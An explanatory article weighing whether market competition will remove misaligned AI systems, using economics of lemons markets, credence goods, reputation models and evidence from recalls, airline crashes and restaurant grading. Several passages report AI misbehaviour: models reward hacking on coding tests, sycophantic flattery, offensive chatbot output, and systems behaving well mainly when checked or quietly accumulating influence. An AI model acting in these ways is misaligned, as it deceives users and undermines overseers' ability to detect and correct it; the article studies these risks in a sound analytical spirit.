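# Will the market weed out misaligned AI systems, or could they persist for decades?

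## What is the argument that buyers will filter out misaligned AI?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its users, its developers or society intended. Some economists and AI researchers expect market competition to solve most of this problem. Customers want systems that do what they ask, so a company that sells a misaligned system should lose business to a company that sells a better one. Economists call this process market selection. Buyers abandoned some dangerous products quickly in the past, but leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes stayed on sale for decades after doctors and scientists first warned about them.

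### Visible and subtle misalignment

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) defines misalignment in economic terms, as a diversion of resources. A firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent spends part of that capacity on something the owner never authorised. An agent that tries to fix a bug and fails has not diverted anything, but one that works on passing its performance tests instead of delivering the software has. Researchers call the latter behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

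A system can also serve its operator faithfully while harming everyone else. Pinter points to work by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit that distinguishes alignment with an operator from alignment with society. Customers have an obvious reason to care about alignment with the operator, but a weaker reason to care about alignment with society.

Failures also differ in how easily a customer can see them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) discuss a list of recent incidents compiled by their opponents, some more obvious than others. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic text and called itself "MechaHitler", which anyone could see was a failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, regularly cheated on coding tasks, which is harder to notice because the customer may receive a program that runs, passes its tests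 and looks finished. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Mild sycophancy is harder to notice because it feels like good service.

Misalignment is subtle if it leaves the system useful and isn't apparent in ordinary use. Hardly anyone doubts that a chatbot that insults customers will lose them. People disagree about whether buyers will also reject AI that writes programs that only look finished, or gives advice that pleases the user but is slightly wrong.

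### The case for relying on competition

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that companies usually cater to their customers, and that those that don't lose out to competitors that do. Laws and regulations constrain them further. Barnett thinks these pressures already affected how OpenAI brought GPT-4 to market, and he sees no strong reason for them to stop as AI systems become more general. He therefore expects consumer preferences and regulation to shape the values of future AI much more than the personal values of its developers will.

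However, Barnett's argument depends on his assumption that somebody solves the technical problems of alignment. It concerns which values firms will then choose to build in. It cannot show that the market will remove a flaw that no firm knows how to remove, because customers would have no better product to switch to. Barnett also concedes that economies of scale will probably concentrate AI development in a few firms, which makes it harder for a competitor to unseat a leading one.

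Barnett's later essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu partly fills the technical gap. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that developers will get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligent system. Barnett and colleagues reply that engineers made cars, aircraft and electricity safer by releasing successive versions, watching what went wrong and adjusting. They say language models improved the same way, becoming far more controllable and better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI deployed its models, observed problems and patched them, not because of any single theoretical discovery. They expect developers to keep having this opportunity through a long middle period, in which AI systems are strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others.

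This is good evidence that the loop works on problems that somebody observes. It is less clear as evidence about aims, because GPT-1 could do little more than continue a piece of text, and part of the later improvement in following instructions is an improvement in ability. The essay also concludes that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems. The two it names, sycophancy and reward hacking, are a further difficulty for the argument because a customer can easily mistake them for good work.

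Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that manufacturers would filter out unsafe AI before it reached buyers. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quotes him telling a press event in Paris, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." Earlier that year he had written on Twitter that, at worst, researchers would fail to find a good way to make such systems safe and would not deploy them. He usually compares AI to the jet engine. In an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet and hoped for the best. In a longer statement that Leong (2023) reproduces in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he says that iterative refinement will make AI safe, and that getting it slightly wrong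 may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but will not wipe out humanity.

The comparison is limited in two ways. First, LeCun's remark applies only if the maker realises that a system is unsafe. A jet engine failure is usually obvious, and investigators can often trace its cause, but a model that slants its advice towards what the user hopes to hear produces no obvious failure to investigate. Second, airliners took decades to become as safe as they are, as LeCun himself told TIME. Their flaws were eventually corrected, but that is compatible with a flaw staying in service for a very long time.

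Robin Hanson, an economics professor, gives the fullest version of this argument in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He expects many organisations to supply many AI systems, with the best system in each field facing several rivals of similar ability. He argues that law and competition push every supplier towards civil, lawful products that give customers more of what they want. In his view, the values implicit in a system's behaviour are roughly those its makers and customers choose. Ordinary use constantly reveals those values, and testers probe them further by putting the system in unusual situations. Makers and customers suffer most of the harm when something goes wrong, so they have good reason to monitor and test.

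Hanson acknowledges that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways they cannot see, or to hurt everyone a little through things like pollution, but he regards such cases as rare. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), called the essay "common sense throughout". But Hanson's argument depends heavily on such cases being rare, and subtle misalignment is by definition a defect that customers do not see in ordinary use.

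There is some sign of the demand that Hanson predicts. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's presentation of itself as the safety-first company has assured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than those of competitors. Corporate buyers evidently pay attention to safety when a seller offers it, but here they responded to the company's positioning, which may or may not reflect how its models behave.

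A more surprising version of the argument does without aligned suppliers altogether. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers a user who can consult several models, each built by a company with its own interests. Suppose that *u* stands for what the user wants and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on for what the providers want. The result needs the user's goal to be a weighted mixture of the providers' goals, with no negative weights:

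*u* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, where every *w* is zero or more.

If that holds, at least approximately, strategic competition can give the user the full benefit of a perfectly aligned model even though no provider supplies one. For example, if the maker of one shopping assistant wants users to spend somewhat more than suits them, and the maker of another wants them to spend somewhat less, the two biases can cancel. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), extends the guarantee to many users with different wants, if companies can commit to different conversation rules for different people.

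Competition among misaligned providers can protect users, but only if the providers are misaligned in sufficiently different directions. If every provider profits when users spend more, all the biases point the same way and no choice of weights recovers what the user wanted.

### Hanson's argument from the economics of agency

Hanson's second argument concerns how much an owner could lose from a misaligned system. He made it in a blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, which argued against the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a gradual failure in which machine learning becomes very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit or few complaints, while those measures drift away from what people care about.

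Hanson sees this as the agency problem that economists already study. An agent is someone paid to help another person, the principal. Because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent may collect something extra, called an agency rent, and the principal may get less of what they wanted, which is called agency failure. Hanson finds it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If an agent produces 100 units of value and the principal loses 10 of them, the principal keeps 90. If a more capable agent produces 200 and the principal loses 20, the principal keeps 180. The principal would be worse off with the better agent only if that agent wasted or kept more than 110 of the 200 units, or over 55 per cent. Christiano's scenario, as Hanson reads it, requires a jump of that kind in the share lost, and Hanson knows of nothing in the large literature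 on agency that supports one.

The literature also does not show that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Economists' models typically assume that agents reason perfectly, yet still predict only modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and argues that it is far from obvious the child would do better with stupid ones. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should bear the burden of argument.

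He also lists conditions that do make agency problems harder, including information and actions hidden from both the principal and other agents, noisy information about outcomes, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. Several of these could plausibly apply to AI systems, particularly when a firm runs many copies of the same model and cannot follow their work. The literature is therefore much less reassuring about intelligent agents whose work nobody can check than about intelligence itself.

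Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the same literature and concluded that it provides little evidence about AI either way. They first argue that Christiano's scenario does not require extraordinary rents, which Christiano confirmed to them. AI systems could collect rents of the usual size, use them to accumulate influence, and do the serious damage later and outside the original task. Agency models measure how much an agent can extract but don't cover what it does with the proceeds.

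The other objections are to the models themselves, nearly all of which assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Such models cannot show that nasty surprises are unlikely, because they exclude them by assumption. Most models also assume that courts will enforce whatever contract the parties sign. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. A small change in a model's set-up can also change its result. Carlier and Davidson still think that new models could be informative. In support of Hanson, they mention that AI systems are easy to copy, so competition among them might keep rents low.

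Hanson disagreed, replying that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, that economists built the theory to describe real relationships, and that one can complain about unproven assumptions in any field. He added that he had made a claim about where the burden of argument lies, and had not offered the literature as strong evidence against high rents. Carlier and Davidson have the stronger argument on the narrower question of what existing models establish, because a model that assumes owners are fully aware of the agent's options cannot be used to estimate how often they will be caught unaware.

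The two sides hardly disagree, though, that principals tolerate modest agency losses, and this matters more for market selection. Employers keep staff who waste some of their time, because their work is worth more than the waste. Hanson's agency argument therefore gives grounds for expecting the damage from misaligned AI to be small, but not for expecting the misalignment to disappear. If AI systems impose losses similar to those from employees, his economics predicts that buyers will keep paying for slightly misaligned systems indefinitely.

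### Five premises

Taken together, these arguments rest on five premises about the buyer of an AI system:

1. The harm from misalignment falls on the buyer.
2. The buyer can detect it.
3. The buyer dislikes it.
4. The buyer can leave for something better.
5. Evidence of the harm reaches buyers undistorted.

Hanson comes close to asserting the premise about who bears the harm when he writes that it falls mostly on makers and customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) takes the opposite view, that the harm typically falls on the public rather than on the organisations that deploy AI. Harm to people who neither bought nor sold the product is called a negative externality. Leaded petrol is a classic case, because its exhaust reached everyone on the street, including people who hadn't bought any.

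LeCun's "if you realize" and the cycle of observing and patching that Barnett and colleagues describe both assume that people can detect the problem. Economists have closely studied how reputation maintains quality when buyers can judge what they bought, and what happens when they can't. The harm from asbestos escaped detection because the cancers it causes often appear several decades after exposure. Holden Karnofsky has stressed a further worry about AI, that a system may behave well mainly when somebody is checking.

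The premise about dislike can fail because people sometimes enjoy what harms them, as smokers enjoyed cigarettes and users may enjoy sycophancy. Cigarettes also cast doubt on the other two premises. Nicotine made it hard to stop, and manufacturers ran a long campaign of manufactured doubt, deliberately making the evidence of harm look uncertain. Social media users face a different obstacle to leaving. A person who leaves a network alone loses the people on it, so users can remain on a service that many of them would prefer to leave together. This is a form of lock-in, where buyers keep a worse product because leaving it, alone or together, is too difficult or expensive.

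Each of these products lasted because at least one premise failed, and usually more than one did. When a premise fails, buyers alone are unlikely to drive a product off the market, but it can still disappear quickly if a regulator bans it, a court awards damages or an insurer refuses cover. Hanson's own proposals on liability and insurance are meant for cases where the product harms outsiders.

### What "persist for decades" could mean

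Leaded petrol was much the same substance in 1930 and 1970, but AI companies replace their leading models every few months, so it is not obvious what could persist. In the narrowest sense, persistence would mean that a particular model, with its flaws, stayed in continuous use for decades. That could happen in neglected industrial software, but it is unlikely for a leading chatbot at the current rate of replacement.

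A trait could last much longer than any model that has it. If each new version flatters its users a little, sycophancy persists even though no single version stays on sale for long. Similarly, cigarette makers repeatedly changed their brands, filters and packaging, but nicotine remained. A training method could last even longer than a trait. Developers who reward models for answers that human raters like, or for passing automatic tests, may remove one bad behavior after another while the same training method keeps producing new ones.

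Rapid replacement is therefore ambiguous evidence, because each new version lets developers correct flaws that someone has noticed and has a reason to fix, but it can also inherit flaws that nobody has noticed. Chatbots have been in mass use only since late 2022, so any claim about whether misaligned traits will or could last for decades is a forecast.

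## Under what conditions does competition remove bad products?

Competition favors profitable firms, so it improves products only when a better product earns its maker more. Economists have spent several decades working out when this happens.

### What selection among firms selects

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) asked how economists can predict anything about firms whose managers cannot know which action will make the most money. He borrowed an answer from biology, which is that firms try many things, for good reasons or bad ones, and those that make a profit survive while those that make losses disappear. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where cars will still be moving later, although none of the drivers planned it.

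To survive competition, a firm needs only a positive profit, which may be far below the greatest possible profit. It earns one by doing better than its actual competitors. Alchian compares this to a race, which somebody wins even if every runner loafs. Selection can act only on products that exist, so at best it might favour the least flattering chatbot on sale.

Alchian also expected firms to imitate whatever successful firms have in common, because managers rarely know which of a rival's habits caused its success. A harmful practice could spread this way if the leading firm happened to have it. He also doubted learning by trial and error, which works only if somebody can tell whether each trial succeeded or failed. When conditions keep changing, a firm may learn only whether a result was tolerable.

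Milton Friedman used selection to defend the standard assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued in 1953 that firms which behave as if they were maximising profit will survive, whatever their managers are thinking (Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). *Special Issue Introduction*, an article on evolutionary theories of organisation, quotes the one exception he allowed, which is that a firm that loses resources can stay in business if outsiders keep adding more. Investors can therefore postpone selection for as long as they are willing to cover the losses.

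Later work weakened Friedman's conclusion even for profit. Blume and Easley describe a result by Dutta and Radner that firms that maximise expected profit are not the most likely to survive. Such a firm pays money out to its owners instead of building up large reserves, so a run of bad luck eventually bankrupts it. In Blume and Easley's own model, prices change as firms grow, so which firms are most profitable depends on which are already large, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

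Competition favours more profitable firms, whether or not their products are better. Suppose two firms sell similar software. The careful firm spends 7 on each copy, while the careless firm skips some testing and spends 6. If buyers can tell the difference and will pay 12 for the better program and 10 for the other, the careful firm earns 5 per copy, the careless firm earns 4, and the careful firm grows faster. If buyers cannot tell the difference, both programs sell for 10, so the careful firm earns only 3 per copy and the careless firm, still earning 4, grows faster. The same happens if buyers can tell the difference but have no reason to pay for it, for example because the flaw harms only other people.

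### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that hidden quality can do more damage than this. In his example, the owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one (a "lemon"), but the buyer doesn't. Good and bad cars must then sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so they don't sell.

In Akerlof's numerical example, with his units converted to thousands of dollars, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so with full information every car could be sold to the benefit of both sides. At a price of $2,000, all the owners are willing to sell, but the average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $2,000 for a random car. If the price drops to $1,500, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw them.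 The average remaining car is worth $750 to its owner and $1,125 to a buyer, so $1,500 is also too much. In general, at any price *p*, the cars on offer are worth an average of *p*/2 to their owners and ¾*p* to buyers, which is always less than *p*, so no cars sell.

Good products leave such a market first, which is close to the opposite of weeding out bad ones. The loss from dishonesty is larger than the amount by which sellers cheat their customers, because it includes the honest business that never takes place. Akerlof mentions Indian housewives who had to pick through rice from the local bazaar for stones that somebody had deliberately added, which were the same colour and shape as the grains.

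The collapse of Akerlof's lemons market depends on sellers knowing more than buyers. In his comparison case, nobody can tell which cars are good, so owners value any car at the average of $1,000, buyers value it at $1,500, and good cars and lemons both sell. An AI company that is unaware of a flaw in its own model is in a similar position. Its customers have no reason to suspect that it is withholding information, so they keep buying and the flawed model stays in use. The lemons problem applies more directly to a company that finds a flaw in internal tests and does not disclose it.

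Used-car markets do exist, and Akerlof lists several institutions that keep such markets going. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. Licences and diplomas certify skill. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less from the same firm. He observes that chain restaurants in the United States are mostly on highways between cities, where customers lack local knowledge.

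### What buyers can learn, and when

The brand-name remedy works only if customers eventually find out that they have bought something bad. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as coats, which shoppers can judge by inspecting them before they pay, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality they learn through use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

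Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples, because the expert who sells the service also tells customers how much of it they need. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing, and that patients recover from an appendectomy in the same way whether or not the appendix was healthy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that customers still worry after paying the bill.

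Field evidence suggests the worry is reasonable. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a US Department of Transportation estimate that more than half of car repairs are unnecessary. It also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in health as well as knowledge, so the Swiss comparison is suggestive at best. American hospitals also deliver more babies by Caesarean section when insurers pay relatively more for it, which is harder to explain away.

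These categories apply better to particular qualities of a product than to whole products. Dulleck and colleagues give petrol as an example of an ordinary good, one with well-known characteristics that needs no inspection. Motorists knew well how leaded petrol ran in their engines, but they had no way to judge its effects on anyone's health.

An AI system likewise has search, experience and credence qualities. A user can see at once how fast a chatbot replies, and can run a short script to learn whether it works. The same user may never learn whether the chatbot's mortgage advice was slightly worse than it should have been. Dulleck and colleagues count the provision of software among their prime examples of credence goods, and a program produced by reward hacking fits the description well. The classification also depends on the buyer's skill, so the same product can be an experience good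 for a bank with its own testing team but a credence good for a retired teacher.

### How reputation keeps firms honest

If buyers find out about bad quality, the prospect of losing them may be enough to keep a firm honest. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when it is. They left out courts and regulators and assumed that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, so the only penalty for cheating is the loss of future sales.

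A simplified version has four quantities. A firm earns a profit of *P* per period beyond what it could earn by doing something else. It could save *c* per period by hiding a defect instead of fixing it. Each period, buyers discover the defect with probability *d*, and if they do, the firm loses all its later profit. The discount factor *D*, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period.

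An honest firm can look forward to profits worth

*P* + *PD* + *PD*² + … = *P*/(1 − *D*).

The part of this that lies in the future, from the next period onwards, is worth *PD*/(1 − *D*) today. A firm that cheats for one period gains *c* immediately and runs a risk *d* of losing that future profit. Honesty therefore pays if

*c* ≤ *P*·*D*·*d*/(1 − *D*).

A firm that intends to cheat for as long as it can faces the same limit. Its expected earnings are worth (*P* + *c*)/(1 − *D*(1 − *d*)), because it collects *P* + *c* each period but keeps its customers for the next one only with probability 1 − *d*. Requiring this to be at most *P*/(1 − *D*) and rearranging gives the same condition.

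With *P* = 10 and *D* = 0.9, the limit depends on detection as follows.

| Chance of discovery per period (*d*) | Largest saving the firm will forgo (*c*) | Average periods until discovery (1/*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 100 |

When buyers have an even chance of discovering the defect, hiding it is worthwhile only if doing so saves the firm more than four times its normal profit, and few defects cost that much to fix. When the chance is one in a hundred, the firm will hide any defect that costs more than 0.9 per period to fix, or 9 per cent of its profit.

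The last column follows from the same probability. A defect survives *n* periods with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ, and buyers take 1/*d* periods on average to discover it. If *d* = 0.01 and each period is three months, the average is 25 years, and the chance that nobody has noticed the defect by then is about 37 per cent. A low detection probability therefore makes firms more willing to hide a defect and lets hidden defects last longer.

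Treating *d* as constant is a simplification. If a product causes a disease that takes twenty years to appear, *d* is close to zero for a long time and then rises, and a new test can raise it suddenly. Klein and Leffler assumed the most favourable case, in which every buyer hears about cheating by the next period, so their model corresponds to *d* = 1. They noted that the temptation to cheat grows if news of cheating spreads more slowly, if uninformed new customers keep arriving, or if people forget.

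Klein and Leffler found that reputation fails in a perfectly competitive market, even with perfect communication. Competition drives the price down to the cost of production, so an honest firm has no extra future profit to lose by cheating. Buyers who understand this refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality, so nobody supplies anything better. Their remedy is a price high enough to make customers worth keeping, an idea they credit to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths earned high wages because of the precious metals entrusted to them. At a real interest rate of 5 per cent, a high enough price exists unless a cheating firm could expand its output by more than twenty times. Money that a firm has spent on its brand can also deter cheating, because the firm cannot recover it after ruining its name.

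Competition therefore encourages honesty by letting disappointed customers switch suppliers, but it also discourages honesty by reducing the profit a supplier would lose if they left. Hanson's picture of many AI suppliers of similar ability is reassuring about the first effect but much less so about the second.

The other terms in the formula can change the result just as much. A firm that expects a rival to overtake it soon, or that is close to bankruptcy, has little interest in distant profits. With an even chance of discovery, lowering *D* from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the limit from 45 to 5. Most customers may also stay after discovering the defect because leaving is too much trouble. If a scandal therefore costs the firm only a tenth of its later profit, the limit with *D* = 0.9 falls from 45 to 4.5.

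Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know which firm made the product and that a disgraced firm cannot return to the industry under a new name. If buyers can't identify the maker, the whole industry shares the damage from one firm's cheating, so each firm has less reason to be careful.

The condition can apply even if the firm doesn't intend to deceive anyone. For an AI developer, *c* could be the cost of searching for a flaw that nobody has complained about and training it out of the model. A developer that cares only about profit won't search for a flaw that users are very unlikely ever to notice.

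### Testing the theory with credence goods

Laboratory experiments support the idea that reputation works for experience goods, whose quality buyers discover after purchase. Dulleck and colleagues report that in an experimental market for such goods (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2007), sellers provided good quality more often when they could build a reputation, and the market worked better still when buyers could choose among sellers.

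Dulleck and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on credence goods, with 936 undergraduates in groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each of 16 rounds, every buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller could find out which. A major treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either kind of problem. A minor treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only minor problems. A treatment was worth 10 to the buyer if it solved the problem and nothing if it failed. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

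The experimenters then switched four conditions on and off, which gave 16 versions of the market:

- Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem.
- Under verifiability, the buyer could see which treatment the seller had provided, and the seller could charge only for that one.
- With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- With competition, buyers could compare the prices of all four sellers and choose among them.

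Dulleck and colleagues measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers together realised. The table shows their results in per cent.

| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation only | Competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither liability nor verifiability | 18 | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| Verifiability only | 16 | 30 | 34 | 46 |
| Liability only | 84 | 72 | 92 | 96 |
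| Both | 81 | 71 | 88 | 93 |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Without any of the four conditions, sellers gave the cheap treatment to 53 per cent of the buyers who needed the expensive one. Just over a quarter of the sellers provided the cheap treatment in every round, and a similar share always provided the right one, even though nothing obliged them to.

Standard theory predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability, but on its own it had no effect. A seller who charges 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one earns 4 on either, so has no motive to provide the wrong one. But sellers rarely posted such prices. The most common pair was 6 and 8, and buyers accepted it. At those prices the seller earns 4 on the minor treatment and only 2 on the major one, and so has a motive to provide the minor treatment even when the buyer needs the major one. Knowing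 what a seller did doesn't help a buyer much without knowing what was needed. A customer with a full record of an AI agent's actions may likewise be unable to tell whether they were the right ones.

When neither liability nor verifiability applied, reputation reduced one kind of fraud, charging for a major treatment after providing a minor one, from 88 to 62 per cent of cases. It did not reduce the number of buyers who received too little treatment, and it had no statistically significant effect on efficiency.

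Competition without liability or verifiability lowered the average price from 7.08 to 5.35 and attracted more buyers, but it did not make sellers more honest. With both competition and reputation, buyers could choose among sellers and remember who had cheated them. They entered the market 85 per cent of the time under these conditions, compared with 45 per cent when they had neither, yet they earned an average of only 0.94 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out.

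Buyers did react to bad treatment. In the versions without liability, reputation or competition, they bought again 57 per cent of the time if their last treatment had worked, but only 32 per cent of the time if it had failed. But buyers as a group learned slowly, because those with minor problems never experienced a failure and some sellers were honest.

Competition can evidently raise efficiency in markets for credence goods, even without seller liability, if buyers have at least partial information. When buyers in Dulleck and colleagues' study could verify the treatment, competition raised efficiency from 16 to 34 per cent. Adding reputation brought it to 46 per cent, still only about half of what liability achieved. Their conclusion that competition does not raise efficiency unless sellers are liable is therefore slightly too strong.

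Reputation had less chance to work in the experiment than in many real markets, because the experiment lasted only 16 rounds, everyone knew when it would end, and buyers could not read each other's reviews. The experiment favored reputation in another way, because buyers could work out from their earnings whether a treatment had failed. The user of a subtly misaligned AI system may not learn that it has failed. Liability in the experiment was also stronger than any real law, since the rules made it impossible to provide too little treatment. A court can only award damages afterwards, to someone who has noticed the harm and can prove it.

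## When have buyers driven out dangerous products quickly?

Share prices are one way to measure what a dangerous product costs its seller. If investors expect customers to leave once a defect becomes public, the company's market value should fall by more than the cost of fixing the defect. Economists have looked for this effect after product recalls and plane crashes.

### Car and drug recalls

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied car and drug recalls in the United States and found that shareholders lost roughly twelve times the recalls' direct cost. If a manufacturer spends $10 million replacing a faulty part and its shares lose $120 million in value, investors must expect another $110 million of damage. That damage could come from lost customers, lawsuits or stricter regulation, and we can't tell which from the share price. Shares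 in competing companies also tended to fall, though they should have risen if buyers were simply moving to safer makers.

Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls. After correcting what they regarded as biases in the original analysis, they found few statistically significant losses for the companies recalling cars or for their competitors. Their criticism does not affect the result for drugs. A difference between cars and drugs is plausible, because the owner of a recalled car usually gets a free repair and keeps the car, while a patient can switch to another medicine the same day.

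A recall happens only after somebody, usually the manufacturer or a regulator, has found a defect. These studies therefore cannot show how long customers would have gone on buying without the recall, and even large losses would be weak evidence of how buyers find defects.

### Airline crashes

A plane crash is much harder to miss than a faulty part. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) examined whether investors distinguish between airlines that caused their crashes and those that did not. After 34 crashes caused by pilot error, the airlines' shares fell by an average of 2.3 per cent over two days. In another 22 crashes, the airline was not at fault, and Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors did not penalise it. Rose (1991) reviews these results and other research on airline safety in *Fear of Flying?*.

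Rose doubts that investors distinguished between blameless airlines and those at fault. Shares in the blameless airlines fell by about half as much, and the estimate is too imprecise for a statistical test to rule out that investors treated both groups alike. Later work on suppliers is also mixed. *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault* (Krieger and Chen, 2015) found that investors' reactions to aircraft makers differed strikingly with their potential fault. But *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2021) found that engine makers suffered financially after crashes whether or not they were responsible.

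The penalty is also small. A 2.3 per cent fall in share value came to about $31 million at 1990 prices, and Mitchell and Maloney attributed a third to a half of it to higher insurance premiums. In the table above for the simplified reputation model, a firm certain to be discovered would forgo a saving of up to 90 per period. If discovery costs it only 2.3 per cent of its later profit instead of all of it, that limit drops to about 2. The limit is lower still because most lapses in training or maintenance don't end in a crash.

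Passengers seem to forget crashes quickly. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that fatal crashes had almost no effect on demand between 1960 and 1977, when the US government still regulated fares and routes. For 13 crashes after deregulation, they estimated that the airline lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. Passengers also avoided particular aircraft only briefly. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the passengers who would normally have booked DC-10 flights avoided them for the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10 per cent of their earlier level.

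Rose points out that a weak passenger reaction to a crash doesn't necessarily mean that reputation has failed. Passengers know that flying carries some risk, so they may learn little about an airline from one crash. If airlines are careful because they expect severe punishment for carelessness, crashes will mostly be bad luck and passengers will have no reason to punish anyone. Passengers who know nothing about safety would react the same way, so the studies can't show whether reputation is very effective or useless.

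The evidence on regulation is easier to interpret. When another DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 per cent of its market value in four days. It lost another 10 per cent when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, grounded every DC-10. After the Sioux City crash, when the FAA did not ground the planes, the company's shares moved with the rest of the market. The FAA also tightened its rules for small commuter airlines in 1978, and their passenger death rate from 1979 to 1985 was less than half its 1970–1978 level. Scheraga and Ornstein likewise concluded in *Market forces and airline safety* that falling share prices do not directly motivate airlines to improve safety.

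One of Rose's findings fits Klein and Leffler's theory better. Among 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986, a rise of five percentage points in operating profit margin was associated with a fall of more than 15 per cent in the fatal accident rate the following year. The link was strongest among small and medium-sized airlines. Firms with more profit to protect may take more care, but they can also afford more maintenance.

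### Restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles

Restaurants are a better test of how buyers use information, because Los Angeles County changed what diners could see. County inspectors had scored every kitchen for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the result. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later county supervisors voted unanimously to put grade cards in restaurant windows, with an A for 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

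In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) matched the inspection records to tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Once a restaurant had to display its card, an A raised revenue by 5.7 per cent, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. A B raised it by 0.7 per cent, and a C lowered it by about 1 per cent. Average inspection scores rose by 5.3 per cent.

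These figures are good evidence that buyers will reward quality they can see, but the cards did not drive many dirty restaurants out of business. A loss of 1 per cent rarely closes a restaurant, and leaving out those that apparently closed made no significant difference to the rise in scores. Existing restaurants scored better, though some of the rise was probably due to lenient inspectors. An unusual number of restaurants began to score exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking the occasional violation to spare a restaurant a B.

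To check whether kitchens had become cleaner, they used hospital records and estimated that compulsory cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent. The estimate became famous, and officials and commentators elsewhere cited it to argue for similar schemes, but it has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to more than two decades. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the cards appeared, and that admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from that peak. The original method also produced almost the same estimated effect in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

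They also found an error in the statistical model. Outside Los Angeles, it forced admissions for foodborne illness and for other digestive disorders to follow the same trend, although foodborne illness admissions were falling and the others were rising. When they used the rest of Southern California as the comparison and let the trends differ, the estimated effect of grading went from a fall of roughly 24 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

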